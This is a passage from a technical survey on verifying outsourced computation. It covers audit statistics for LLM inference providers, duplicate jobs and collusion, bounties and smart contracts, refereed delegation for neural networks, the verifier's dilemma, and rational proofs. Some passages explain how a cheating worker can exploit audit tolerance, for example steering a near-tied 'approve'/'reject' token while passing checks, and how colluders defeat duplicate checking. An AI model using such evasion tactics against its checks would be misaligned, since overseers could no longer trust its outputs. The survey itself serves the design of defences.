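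The principal can instead count a worker's flags over many audits. A worker that cheats on 10% of jobs would fail about 11.7% of VeriLLM's checks, compared with 1.9% for an honest one. If the principal dismisses workers with seven or more flags in 100 audits, it dismisses the cheating worker 96% of the time and an honest one 0.3% of the time. Over 100 such batches of audits, an honest worker still has a 27% chance of dismissal. Judging 300 audits together, with dismissal at 18 flags, reduces both error rates to below 0.1%.

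Guo and colleagues also count flags. With 3,000 audits a day and an f of one in 100,000, an honest provider has a 3% chance of at least one flag each day, so rejecting providers after a single flag would reject an honest one about once a month. They therefore allow three flags a day, which lowers the daily chance of a wrongful rejection to less than one in ten million. However, the cheat in their example averages only three flags a day, so it escapes on about 65% of days and has about a 5% chance of lasting a week. Adding up flags across days and rejecting at the fourth would catch this cheat with 95% confidence after about 7,750 audits, instead of the 21,000 that a week of separate daily tests takes.

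The weak point in this calculation is the value of f. Guo and colleagues tested only thousands of honest answers and saw no false flags, so they estimated f by extrapolating from the most extreme honest results. Directly confirming a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 honest runs without a flag. A few thousand such runs can rule out only rates above roughly 0.1%. If f were 0.1%, an honest provider would get as many flags as the cheat in the example gets by cheating, and would often be rejected under the daily limit of three.

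Counting flags also assumes that false flags are independent, but an honest worker with unusual software may fail repeatedly. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly on different software, from Hugging Face, and got an average gap of 0.06, leaving out tokens that the auditor's settings excluded. That was larger than the gap with an 8-bit cache (0.02) or 4-bit weights (0.05). Their main results don't count the Hugging Face runs as acceptable variation. A worker using that software would therefore keep failing, however many audits the principal averaged over. The section on deposits discusses how the ratio of f to d also affects which workers an open market can keep.

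Some mismatches come from an unclear agreement. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's looked like those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their difference. A contract that specifies the template, the software and the precision would prevent many of these disputes. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend that providers adopt a standard way of choosing tokens.

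A flag can also reveal a fault at an honest provider. Karvonen and colleagues report that a bug kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most probable tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. A customer in such a case has reason to want a refund, but a fine designed to deter fraud would be harsh.

### What the tolerance lets through

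If a cheat looks no different from an honest run on other hardware, d equals f and no fine can deter it. Light quantization can be this hard to distinguish. In one comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, the average gap from the auditor's H200 was 0.02 for an honest run on an A100 but only 0.01 for a run with 8-bit weights on an H200. They suggest using an 8-bit cache to set how much variation the auditor will accept. A rational worker will take any saving that passes the test, so the principal should either pay the price of the cheaper version or require hardware that makes it detectable.

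For many buyers, lower precision will reduce quality only slightly, as it did in the exam scores of Cai and colleagues' 8-bit copy. Guo and colleagues argue that lower precision mainly adds random errors in both directions, whereas a different model shifts the probabilities systematically. But safety or bias can change even when the average gap is small or the exam score is good. Precision also matters more to a buyer who needs to reproduce a result exactly, or who relies on long chains of reasoning in which an early difference can grow.

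A malicious worker can exploit the audit's tolerance for mismatches. Where honest runs disagree about a token, the worker can choose whichever plausible option it prefers, usually from two or three. At a mismatch rate of 2%, a 1,000-token answer has about 20 such places. Most offer harmless alternatives such as "river" and "stream", but if the model gives "approve" and "reject" almost equal probability, the worker can decide the outcome and still pass the audit.

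## Using other workers as checkers: duplicate jobs, disputes and collusion

The audits described so far require the principal, or someone it trusts, to be able to re-run or inspect part of the work. A principal without that ability can give the same job to two workers and compare the results. It accepts results that match and audits only when they differ. Honest workers' results match if their machines agree or the comparison allows for small numerical differences. The principal then never has to audit them, but it has to pay both workers for the same job.

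Matching results can still be wrong. Two workers searching a recording for an alien signal may both skip the analysis and answer "no". Belenkiy and colleagues start with the worst case, in which a share h of workers is always honest and all the others return the same lazy answer. If the principal gives the job to m workers drawn at random, a lazy worker escapes only when the other m − 1 are lazy too. Its chance of exposure is therefore 1 − (1 − h)ᵐ⁻¹ (Theorem 4), which replaces the audit rate in the deterrence condition. In the running example, where the fee and the honest cost are 400 and the fine is 600, the chance of exposure has to reach 40%. This requires 40% of all workers to be always honest if two workers do each job, or 23% if three do.

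The principal can also audit a share t of the jobs on which everyone agrees. A lazy worker then escapes only if all its partners are also lazy and the principal doesn't audit the job, so its chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − t)(1 − h)ᵐ⁻¹. Theorem 5 in the paper gives 1 − (1 − t)(hᵐ + (1 − h)ᵐ), which is the chance that the principal checks a job. Suppose a tenth of workers are honest and each job goes to two of them at random. By the printed formula, auditing 27% of matching results would be enough to deter cheating. But a lazy worker's chance of exposure would then be 34%, and it would gain about 59 per job by cheating. To prevent this, the principal has to audit a third of matching results.

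### Both honest or both lazy

A principal rarely knows how many workers are honest by nature, so Belenkiy and colleagues next suppose that none are. These are one worker's earnings per job if lazy workers always give the same wrong answer:

| | Partner is honest | Partner is lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Lazy | −600 | 400 |

Each worker does best by matching its partner, whether the partner is honest or lazy. Both being honest and both being lazy are therefore equilibria, and the workers prefer the lazy one.

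A bounty removes the incentive to join a lazy partner. When the results differ, the principal audits the job and pays an extra 500 to the worker that was right. An honest worker with a lazy partner now earns 500, more than the 400 it would earn by being lazy too, so a worker does best by being honest whatever its partner does. The lazy worker's fine and unpaid fee come to 1,000, which covers the bounty and an audit costing up to 500. If the threat keeps both workers honest, the principal never pays the bounty.

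Theorem 6 requires a bounty of at least r/(1 − q), where q is the chance that the lazy answer is right. The minimum is about 400 for guesses that are almost never right, but 40,000 for a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, so the workers should again hash their intermediate results. The theorem also requires a fine above zero, but a very small fine is enough only when guesses are nearly always wrong. If a free shortcut is right half the time, a lazy worker with an honest partner profits unless the fine is at least 400.

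With hashing, two lazy workers that invent their intermediate results separately produce different hashes, so the principal audits them and both pay the fine. The bounty then matters mainly against workers that coordinate. Belenkiy and colleagues have the principal pair workers with new partners for every job, because two workers that meet repeatedly could learn to be lazy together.

Malicious workers can also force the principal to audit a job by returning a wrong result when the other worker returns a correct one. Suppose 5% of workers belong to one malicious group, which has to pay its fines out of its fees. If we ignore its computing costs, the group can afford to give wrong results on 40% of its assignments, which forces audits on up to 4% of all jobs (Theorem 9). Raising the fine to 3,600 lowers that limit to 1% of jobs. The group can get a wrong result accepted only when both workers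 on a job belong to it, which happens on one job in 400.

### Duplicating only some jobs

Sending every job to two workers doubles the fees, so Pham and colleagues duplicate a random share of jobs and don't tell the workers which. In their model, workers return hashed intermediate results and don't coordinate, so two results match only if both are right.

Suppose the principal duplicates 25 of every 100 jobs. It makes 125 assignments, and 50 of them are halves of a duplicated job, so each worker faces a 40% chance that someone else is doing the same work. In general, if the principal duplicates a share α of jobs, this chance is 2α/(1 + α). Putting it into the deterrence condition in place of the audit rate, with the fee equal to c, gives

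α = c/(2F + c).

The total cost per job is c + c²/(2F + c), or 500 in the example. This is the main case of Proposition 5. The comparison below uses the contracts from the section on fees and fines, with an audit cost of 1,200 and a maximum fee of 1,000:

| Fine | Share of jobs duplicated | Cost with duplication | Cost with audits, one fee | Cost with audits, two fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 800 | 1,386 | 880 |
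| 100 | 67% | 667 | 1,286 | 836 |
| 600 | 25% | 500 | 880 | 700 |

If the fine F is large enough for the principal to audit while paying the minimum fee, duplication is cheaper than auditing when the cost of an audit, γ, exceeds c(F + c)/(2F + c), where c is the cost of the job. For a job that costs 400, this threshold is 400 with no fine, 250 with a fine of 600, and close to 200 with a very large fine. A principal whose audits cost at least as much as the job (γ ≥ c) should always duplicate. Duplication can be cheaper even when an audit costs less than a second fee, because one duplicated job tests two workers. If an audit costs less than half as much as the job, auditing is better as long as the principal has the capacity for it.

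When audit capacity runs out, the principal can combine audits with duplicate jobs. Suppose an audit costs 200, the fine is 100, and the principal can audit 40% of jobs. It should audit the full 40% and duplicate a third of its jobs, for a total cost of 613. If it relied on a single worker, it would have to raise the fee to 900, for a total cost of 980.

Proposition 6 shows that hiring more than two workers for a job never reduces the total cost. Hiring a second worker adds one fee and tests both workers, while hiring a third adds another fee but tests only one more.

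Pham and colleagues fine both workers when their results differ, without finding out which was wrong. Rational workers never trigger this rule, but it is harsh on an honest worker whose partner makes a mistake. A malicious competitor could also use it against a rival by sending a fake result. The competitor would lose only the fine of 600, while the honest rival would lose 1,000 because it also spent 400 on the work. The rule also brings back an equilibrium in which both workers are lazy, because a worker with a lazy partner will pay the fine on duplicated jobs even if it does the work. When exactly 25% of jobs are duplicated, lazy pairs and honest pairs both break even on average. Pham and colleagues expect workers to settle on honesty because it is the more attractive equilibrium, which is strictly true once the principal duplicates slightly more than 25% of jobs.

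### When workers talk to each other

The savings depend on workers not knowing which jobs the principal has duplicated. Workers might tell each other which jobs they have, a possibility Khouzani, Pham and Cid examine in *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion* (2014). A worker that learns it is alone on a job can cheat undetected unless the principal audits that job, so duplicating some jobs does not deter cheating on the rest. With an audit cost of 1,200 and a fine of 600, the principal's cheapest option among contracts that pay a single fee is then to duplicate every job, which costs 800 instead of 500.

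If the workers also coordinate their answers, matching results don't show that either worker did the job. They can invent one set of intermediate results, hash it, and both send the same hash. The principal could audit some matching results to make such collusion unprofitable, but Khouzani and colleagues prove that it should then stop duplicating jobs altogether (Proposition 3). Two colluding workers behave like one, so the principal can audit a single worker at the same rate and save the second fee.

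They therefore return to the bounty, this time for a principal that can't audit every dispute. Suppose the principal duplicates every job, audits 70% of the jobs on which the results differ, and pays 1,000 to a worker that the audit proves right. If it doesn't audit a dispute, it pays both workers their normal 400. A worker that secretly does the job honestly while its partner sends the agreed fake earns

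0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 400 − 400 = 420.

That is more than the 400 it would earn by colluding. A worker that sends a fake while its partner is honest loses 300 on average. The principal needs enough capacity to audit about two thirds of its jobs for the threat to be credible, but it uses none of it if the workers are honest. Paying each worker 500 instead of 400 in an unaudited dispute lowers this share to 60%.

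The total cost is 800 per job, compared with 880 for auditing a single worker under a one-fee contract. But the two-fee contract from Pham and colleagues' earlier paper costs only 700 here and doesn't involve a second worker, so collusion can't undermine it. However, it relies on the principal keeping its promise to audit, which workers find hard to monitor.

The gain from betrayal is also small. If the workers had an enforceable agreement that penalized betrayal by more than 20, betrayal would be unprofitable. Khouzani and colleagues assume that colluders can't make such agreements, and note that if they could, they might even arrange for one of them to win the bounty and share it.

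### Paying a colluder to report the other

Colluders can write enforceable agreements on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that holds deposits and pays them out under fixed rules. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, designed a sequence of three such contracts. They used only two workers per job because of cost. By their estimate, moving to Amazon's cloud saved firms 50% to 69% of their computing costs. A firm could therefore buy every job twice without spending more than it would in-house, but three copies would usually cost more.

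The "Prisoner's contract" is between the principal and the two workers. Each worker places a deposit, which serves as the fine F. If the results differ, a trusted third party re-runs the job for a fee of γ. A cheat loses its deposit, which pays the third party, and the remainder goes to the honest worker. With a deposit of 2,000 and a third-party fee of 1,200, a worker earns:

| | Partner is honest | Partner sends the agreed fake |
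|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 800 |
| Sends the agreed fake | −2,000 | 400 |

Honesty is the better choice in both columns. In general, the deposit has to exceed c + γ, here 1,600.

The workers can defeat this with a secret "Colluder's contract". The ringleader offers the other worker a bribe of, say, 100, and both place a further deposit that they lose if they don't submit the agreed wrong result. Dong and colleagues calculate that with a deposit above 2,700, each worker does best by following the plan, whatever the other does. The ringleader then earns 300 and its partner 500, and the principal accepts the wrong result.

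In response, the principal offers a "Traitor's contract" to the first worker that reports the collusion. The reporter waits until the ringleader has signed the Colluder's contract, then signs with the principal, and then signs with the ringleader. It submits the agreed fake answer under the main contract, so it keeps its collusion deposit, and gives the principal the right answer separately. The principal calls in the third party, which finds that both official results are wrong. The ringleader loses its 2,000 deposit and the bribe. The principal repays the reporter's lost deposit and pays it the normal fee of 400 plus a reward of 800. Including the bribe and after the cost of doing the job, the reporter makes 900, compared with 500 for staying loyal. The lost deposits cover most of the principal's payments, so it pays 400 overall for a correct answer.

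A worker that falsely reports collusion forfeits 1,200, the cost of the third party's work. Neither worker proposes collusion, because each knows that the other would report it. Dong and colleagues prove that honest work is the only equilibrium of the full game that satisfies a strict test of rationality. In 2017, running each contract on the Ethereum blockchain cost less than a dollar.

This defence works only if the workers have separate interests, because a company that secretly owns both gains nothing by betraying itself. It also requires that the colluders can't punish each other for reporting, for example through a clause that gives the ringleader the partner's collusion deposit whenever the principal calls in the third party. Dong and colleagues also leave out bribes from outsiders, such as a competitor who wants a wrong result. They suggest larger deposits in that case, but the deposit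 in this example is already five times the fee.

### Settling a dispute by checking one step

All of these contracts need someone to decide which worker is right, which so far has meant rerunning the whole job. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how a client with little computing power can settle the dispute with very little work. The method, refereed delegation, guarantees the correct answer as long as at least one worker is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

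The method relies on the fact that if two workers start from the same input and finish with different results, their computations must first differ at some step. Each worker records the computer's state (the contents of its memory) after every step and can commit to any of these states with a hash. The referee, who can be the principal, finds the first difference by repeatedly halving the range of steps to search.

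Suppose the job has a million steps. The referee asks both workers for the hash of the state after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the first difference comes later, and the referee next asks about step 750,000. If they don't match, the first difference comes earlier, and the referee asks about step 250,000. Each round halves the range, and since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one. The workers now agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. The referee runs that step and sees which of them is right.

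A worker can't avoid being caught by lying during the search. The honest worker always gives correct hashes, so any state both workers agree on is correct. Whatever the other worker claims, the search ends at a step that starts from a correct state, and only the honest worker's next state follows from it. The referee doesn't need the whole memory to check this step. If the workers commit to the memory in pieces, as described in the first section, they can reveal only the pieces the step uses, and the referee can check these against the agreed hash.

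Refereed delegation cuts the referee's cost of settling a dispute from about c to almost nothing. The principal then has no reason to fine both workers when they disagree, and an honest worker need not fear a careless or malicious partner. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) applies the same search to a contract for two rational workers. It points out that such a contract cannot guarantee honest answers in a dispute, because a worker that expects no dispute loses nothing by planning to answer falsely in one. The contract can still ensure that both workers compute the job honestly, which is all the principal needs.

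With more than two workers, the referee repeats the search and eliminates at least one liar each time. According to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the honest worker's effort under this method grows in proportion to the number of parties in the dispute. In an open system, an attacker with many accounts could therefore make an honest worker defend the same result repeatedly.

### Disputes over training and running models

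Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs. A neural network is harder to referee, because its state can take up many gigabytes and one training step involves a lot of parallel computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to neural networks. Most of the team works for Gensyn, which develops networks for machine-learning computation.

Hashing the complete training state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 15 seconds, too long to repeat after every step. Verde's workers therefore save and hash only some states during training. If their final results differ, they send the referee all these hashes at once, and the referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge. The workers then re-run that interval and hash more finely spaced states within it. With 100 hashes per round, each round narrows the range by a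 factor of 100, so a dispute over a million steps takes three rounds instead of the 20 needed if each round halved the range.

The more states the workers save during training, the less of it they have to re-run later. With 20 saved states per round, they re-run less than 6% of the job and store a few hundred gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model. With 100, they re-run about 1% but store several terabytes.

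Once the referee has found the disputed training step, it looks for the disputed operation within that step. A training step is a long list of operations, such as matrix multiplications, in an order that both workers know. Each worker hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation on which their records differ. If the workers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, it traces the input back to the stored state or to an earlier operation on which they agreed. The referee has to compute something only if they disagree about an output, and then it runs just that operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

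The search works only if honest workers get identical results, so the team also wrote a library, RepOps, that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. It works across different types of Nvidia GPU, unlike the EigenAI service described earlier, but it is much slower. The extra running time compared with standard software was:

| Model | GPU | Generating answers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
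| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Two workers fine-tuning the largest model therefore use about four and a half times as much GPU time as one worker with standard software. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs multiply the work by at least 10,000. Their GPU comparison uses 32-bit numbers throughout, but many providers run models faster in 16 bits, so the slowdown relative to a normal commercial service is probably larger. The library also supported only one GPU per worker, whereas companies train large models on many at once.

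This slowdown affects every job, including those that only one worker runs. If the cost of honest work in the running example rises by 67%, from 400 to 668, Pham and colleagues' contract has to duplicate 36% of jobs instead of 25%, and the total cost rises from 500 to 907. A principal that can audit with one of the tolerant tests from the previous section may well spend less. Refereed delegation is more attractive when the principal can't run the model at all, or when it has to prove to others which worker was wrong.

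### Why checkers stop checking

In the contracts above, the second worker receives a fee for doing the job. Many blockchain systems avoid this expense by accepting a worker's result unless somebody challenges it. The worker places a deposit, and a successful challenger receives a reward. Arun and colleagues trace several of these systems, including Truebit, Arbitrum and Optimism, back to refereed delegation.

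A checker earns nothing when the result is right. If the threat of a challenge keeps all workers honest, a checker spends 400 re-running each job for no reward, so it stops checking. The workers can then cheat without being caught. Luu and colleagues named this the verifier's dilemma in a 2015 study of Ethereum. *It Takes Two* (2024) states it as a theorem: in the type of game it considers, no system of payments has an equilibrium in which the worker and the checkers are all certain to be honest.

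A larger reward reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If exposing a cheat earns 1,000, checking is worthwhile only when at least 40% of results are wrong. If it earns 40,000, the threshold falls to 1%. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) argues more generally that for any fixed reward, if cheating is rare enough, the expected reward won't cover the cost of checking.

The result is another inspection game, like the one between a worker and a principal that can't commit to audits. *opML* (2024), which describes a system for running machine-learning models on behalf of blockchains, finds that its worker and checker have no stable pair of fixed choices, so it uses an equilibrium in which both act at random. Suppose a single checker receives the cheat's fine of 600 and unpaid fee of 400. The worker then cheats on 40% of jobs and the checker checks 40% of them, so 24% of jobs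 end with an undetected wrong result. With a fine of 39,600, both rates fall to 1%, and about 1% of jobs end with an undetected wrong result. That may be tolerable for some purposes, but it requires a deposit of 99 times the fee.

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposes changes to Ethereum that include rewards for finding errors and penalties for false alarms. The penalties discourage challenges to correct results, which a large reward might otherwise attract. But they can't pay checkers for the time spent confirming correct results, so that payment has to come from another source.

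One solution is to plant errors so that there are always some to find. Truebit's design does this and pays a large prize to checkers that catch them. If 1% of the results sent to a checker contain a planted error and the prize is 40,000, the checker earns an average of 400 per job by checking, even if no worker ever cheats. This solves the dilemma as long as checkers can't distinguish planted errors from real ones and nobody tells them where the planted errors are. It doesn't make checking cheaper, because the prizes add up to what the principal would have paid for the same checks directly.

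The principal can also audit the checker by planting errors. It pays the checker a fee of 400 for each job. If the checker passes a planted error, the principal takes back the fee and charges a fine of 600. The deterrence condition is the same as before, with the checker as the worker, so 40% of its jobs would have to contain planted errors. Raising the fine to 39,600 reduces the share to 1%. The principal knows which errors it planted, so it doesn't need another checker to check the first.

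A simpler solution is to choose a random share of jobs and pay a second worker the ordinary fee to do them again. The principal must hide the first result so that the second worker can't copy it. The second worker earns its fee by producing its own result, whether or not it exposes anyone. If it makes a result up, the two results will differ and a referee will find out. In the running example, a principal that openly appoints checkers has to check 40% of jobs, at a cost of 160 per job. Pham and colleagues' contract costs only 100 extra because neither worker knows whether it is doing an original job or a check, so each duplicated job tests both workers.

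The protocol in *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) also relies on random checks. Zhang and Wang say it has only one equilibrium, in which every rational participant is always honest, and that it adds a manageable amount of computation. Both work for Hyperbolic Labs, which sells access to AI models. Random checks can in principle support an honest equilibrium when the checker has to submit its own result for comparison, despite the apparent conflict with the theorem in *It Takes Two*. The reasoning behind that theorem concerns a checker that can report "correct" without doing any work or taking any risk.

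An equilibrium of this kind only ensures that no participant can gain by changing its behaviour alone. It doesn't protect against a group that acts together, or against one owner with many accounts. If one owner controls a quarter of the workers from which the system draws its checkers, there is a one-in-four chance that a fake result from one of its accounts will be checked and approved by another. An audit rate of 40% then exposes the cheat only 30% of the time, and the rate has to rise to 53% to deter cheating. If the owner controls half of the workers, the rate has to be 80%. If it controls more than 60% of the workers, a fine of 600 isn't enough to deter cheating even when every job is checked.

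## Payment rules under which the true answer earns the most

The schemes described so far deter cheating by catching some wrong results. Azar and Micali's *Rational Proofs* (2012) showed that a principal can reward the right answer without learning for certain whether a given answer is right. In a rational proof, the principal runs a small random test and pays the worker by a formula that combines the test result with the worker's answer. The true answer earns the most on average, so a rational worker gives it.

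The formula comes from the theory of forecasting. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 30%, neither rain nor sunshine shows that the forecast was wrong. A buyer can still reward accuracy with a scoring rule, which sets the payment from the stated probability and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster earns the most on average by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if the forecaster earns less on average by stating any other. Azar and Micali use a strictly proper rule that Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts.

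### Paying for a count

Suppose a principal has a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables and wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ possible inputs satisfy it. Testing one input is easy, but nobody knows a method that quickly counts the satisfying inputs for every formula.

The worker reports m, the fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula. The principal then tests one input at random. The result b is 1 if the input satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, and the principal pays

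1 − (b − m)².

Let μ be the true fraction. Since b is 1 with probability μ, the worker's average payment is

μ(1 − (1 − m)²) + (1 − μ)(1 − m²) = 1 − μ(1 − μ) − (m − μ)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when m = μ. Reporting m instead of μ therefore costs the worker (m − μ)² on average. Azar and Micali's version pays twice as much, so the best report is the same.

With ten variables there are 1,024 inputs. If 256 of them satisfy the formula, the worker can expect:

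| Reported count | Payment if b = 1 | Payment if b = 0 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 128 | 0.234 | 0.984 | 0.797 |
| 256 (true) | 0.438 | 0.938 | 0.8125 |
| 257 | 0.439 | 0.937 | 0.812499 |
| 512 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Squaring the error is essential. If the principal paid 1 − |b − m| instead, reporting the true count would earn 0.625 on average, less than the 0.75 earned by reporting zero.

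The principal does almost no work, and the worker sends only its answer. However, the test does not verify the count, because either result could occur with any count from 1 to 1,023.

### Why a worker would rather guess

A worker that reports 257 instead of 256 loses (1/1,024)² of the maximum payment on average, or about one millionth. The reward gap is the least a worker can lose on average by giving a wrong answer. In this example, with n variables, the gap is 1/4ⁿ of the maximum payment, so each extra variable makes it four times smaller.

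If computing were free, even a loss of about a millionth of the maximum payment would be enough to make a rational worker count correctly. But suppose the count costs the worker 400 and the maximum payment is 1,000. An honest worker earns 812.5 on average and keeps 412.5 after costs. A worker that reports one half without looking at the formula earns 750 whatever the test shows, and keeps all of it. To make every possible error cost the worker more than the 400 it could save, the principal would have to raise the maximum payment above 400 × 4¹⁰, or about 419 million.

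The worker can also estimate the count from a sample. Testing 100 random inputs costs it about 39 and leaves an average squared error of at most 1/400. If the maximum payment is 1,000, the worker loses at most 2.5 in payment on average and saves 361 by not computing the exact count. At realistic prices, the principal therefore pays for an estimate it could have made just as cheaply itself.

### Making a wrong answer cost more

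Azar and Micali responded in 2013 by looking for problems with a larger reward gap. Azar (2014) explains in *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs* that the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer must exceed the cost of computing the right one. His schemes achieve this with a budget that grows as a power of the input size, whereas counting problems like the one above need an exponential budget under standard assumptions. The principal's computing time grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

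The basic component is a threshold gate, which outputs 1 if at least k of its n input bits are 1. The worker reports how many bits are 1, and the principal reads one bit at random and pays by Brier's rule. A wrong count costs the worker at least 1/n² of the maximum payment. With 1,000 bits, that is again one millionth. But the honest worker has to read only 1,000 bits, whereas a formula with 1,000 variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

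Even so, the budget is far too large to be practical. If reading each bit costs the worker 1, an honest count costs 1,000, and the maximum payment has to reach a billion before every wrong count loses the worker more than 1,000.

Azar extends the scheme to several layers of gates. The principal picks a random input to the top gate and asks the worker about the gate that produced it, and so on down to the original data. A worker might lie about a lower layer to improve its score on the one above, so the principal pays much more for the lower layers. With d layers, the budget grows as n²ᵈ.

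For general computations, Azar drops the scoring rule and has the worker send the value at every gate. The principal checks one gate at random and pays $1,000 if its output follows from its inputs, and nothing otherwise. This resembles the spot checks of committed records described earlier, except that a worker caught in an error loses the payment instead of being fined. If the computation has a million gates and one is wrong, the worker loses a tenth of a cent on average.

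In 2014, Guo, Hubacek, Rosen and Vald introduced rational arguments, which assume the worker has only realistic computing power, so the principal can also use cryptography. A worker that is wrong noticeably often must lose a noticeable amount, meaning at least one over some fixed power of the input size. The principal can then scale up the payments until the loss covers the worker's effort, without needing an exponential budget. Their scheme covered computations that a circuit with few layers can do in parallel. *Rational Sumchecks* (Guo, Hubacek and colleagues, 2015) extended it to every polynomial-time computation, using a single exchange of messages.

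### Workers that answer many jobs badly

Scaling up the payments doesn't ensure that the true answer earns the most if the worker can use the time saved by giving a fast, wrong answer to take more jobs. *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) points out that the worker can then earn more from many such answers than from one right one.

In the counting example, an honest worker that needs an hour per job earns at most 1,000 an hour. A worker that reports one half every time earns 750 per job but can answer thousands of jobs in that hour. Doubling the payments doubles what both workers earn, so the guesser stays ahead.

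The principal could deduct 750 from every payment, so that a report of one half earns nothing. But some honest workers would then owe money after an unlucky test, so the principal would need to collect a deposit from workers beforehand. An honest worker would also earn nothing when exactly half of the inputs satisfy the formula.

Campanelli and Gennaro therefore define a stronger requirement, sequential composability. A worker that puts a given amount of effort into doing one job honestly must earn at least as much, apart from a tiny allowance for luck, as one that spreads the same effort over many jobs. A payment rule meets this requirement if a worker that does a fraction δ of the work on a job earns at most about a fraction δ of the honest payment.

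Their protocol approaches this by tracing the answer back through the computation:

1. The worker sends its answer and the two numbers that went into the last operation.
2. The principal checks that operation, then picks one of the two numbers at random.
3. The worker sends the two numbers behind the chosen one, and the principal repeats the check.
4. When they reach the original input, the principal compares the worker's numbers with its own data. It pays the full fee if every check has passed and nothing otherwise.

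If the answer is false and the last operation checks out, at least one of the two numbers that went into it must be false too. At each layer, the principal has at least a one-half chance of picking a false number, so with d layers it exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/2ᵈ. With ten layers, a worker that does the whole computation and then lies can escape 99.9% of the time.

A worker that skips work does much worse, because it can't supply true numbers for the parts it skipped. For example, computing one output of a fast Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, takes ten layers of operations when there are 1,024 input values. The first layer contains half of the operations, the second a quarter, and so on. A worker that computes only the first layer does half of the work and passes half of the time. If it computes the first three, it does 87.5% of the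 work and passes 87.5% of the time. Its average pay is therefore proportional to its effort, and it gains nothing by spreading that effort over more jobs.

This result assumes that the computation has a regular layout, that the worker can't guess results it hasn't computed, and that the worker decides what to compute before the questions start. Without the last assumption, the worker could compute only the numbers the principal asks about. The principal can enforce it by refusing to pay for slow replies. Campanelli and Gennaro later described the earlier results as covering only ad hoc cases, and designed composable protocols for a broader class of computations, those that need little memory.

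### Which computations the schemes cover

| Scheme | Computations covered | Least a wrong answer costs, as a share of the maximum payment |
|---|---|---|
| Azar and Micali, 2012 | Counting the inputs that satisfy a formula with n variables | 1/4ⁿ |
| Azar, 2014 | Threshold gates in a fixed number d of layers | About 1/n²ᵈ |
| Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015 | Circuits with d layers, where d is small | 1/2ᵈ |
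| Guo, Hubacek and colleagues, 2015 | Any computation that takes polynomial time | One over a power of the input size |

Azar and Micali also showed that rational proofs with a fixed number of rounds cover a whole hierarchy of counting problems. If the number of rounds can grow with the input, they cover exactly the same problems as ordinary interactive proofs, in which the principal questions a worker that may be malicious. A second worker can shorten the messages. The two-worker proofs in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) handle optimisation problems such as finding the longest path through a network, with messages whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input size.

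A payment scheme for a single worker can't combine very short messages with a large reward gap on hard problems. If the exchange is short enough, the principal can find the answer without the worker by estimating the average payment for every possible exchange and picking the highest. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro use this argument in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* to rule out such schemes for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, unless those problems are also easy to solve.

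The same paper presents a rational argument for polynomial-time computations that, unlike the 2015 scheme, is meant to run on ordinary hardware. It combines cryptographic commitments with Campanelli and Gennaro's layer-by-layer questioning, and the principal reads only a few parts of the input. The reward gap is still small. For a computation with about a million steps, the principal has to repeat the questioning about 10,000 times for a wrong answer to cost the worker 1% of its payment. (The paper gives 5%, but its formula yields 1%.) To guarantee a loss of at least 400, the principal would have to pay about 40,600. A worker that skips most of the job would probably lose far more than 1%, so a smaller payment may be enough in practice, though without the guarantee.

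### Compared with an audit and a cryptographic proof

With an audit, the principal learns whether a particular result is wrong, and can then replace the result and dismiss the worker. A low payment under a scoring rule is not evidence of cheating, because in the counting example an honest worker receives only 0.438 a quarter of the time. The layer-by-layer protocol is closer to an audit in this respect, since a failed check exposes a false number.

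In return, the principal doesn't need to fine the worker. Campanelli and Datta's *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational* lists this among the advantages of rational proofs, along with the light burden on the worker. The principal only decides how much to pay, so a worker with no savings can take the job.

Whether a scoring rule pays best for the truth also depends on the worker's attitude to risk. Unlike Pham and colleagues' single-fee contract, Brier's rule leads a risk-averse worker to move its report towards one half, where the payment is certain. If a worker's utility is the square root of its money, and it has no other money, its best report is about 313 satisfying inputs when the true number is 256.

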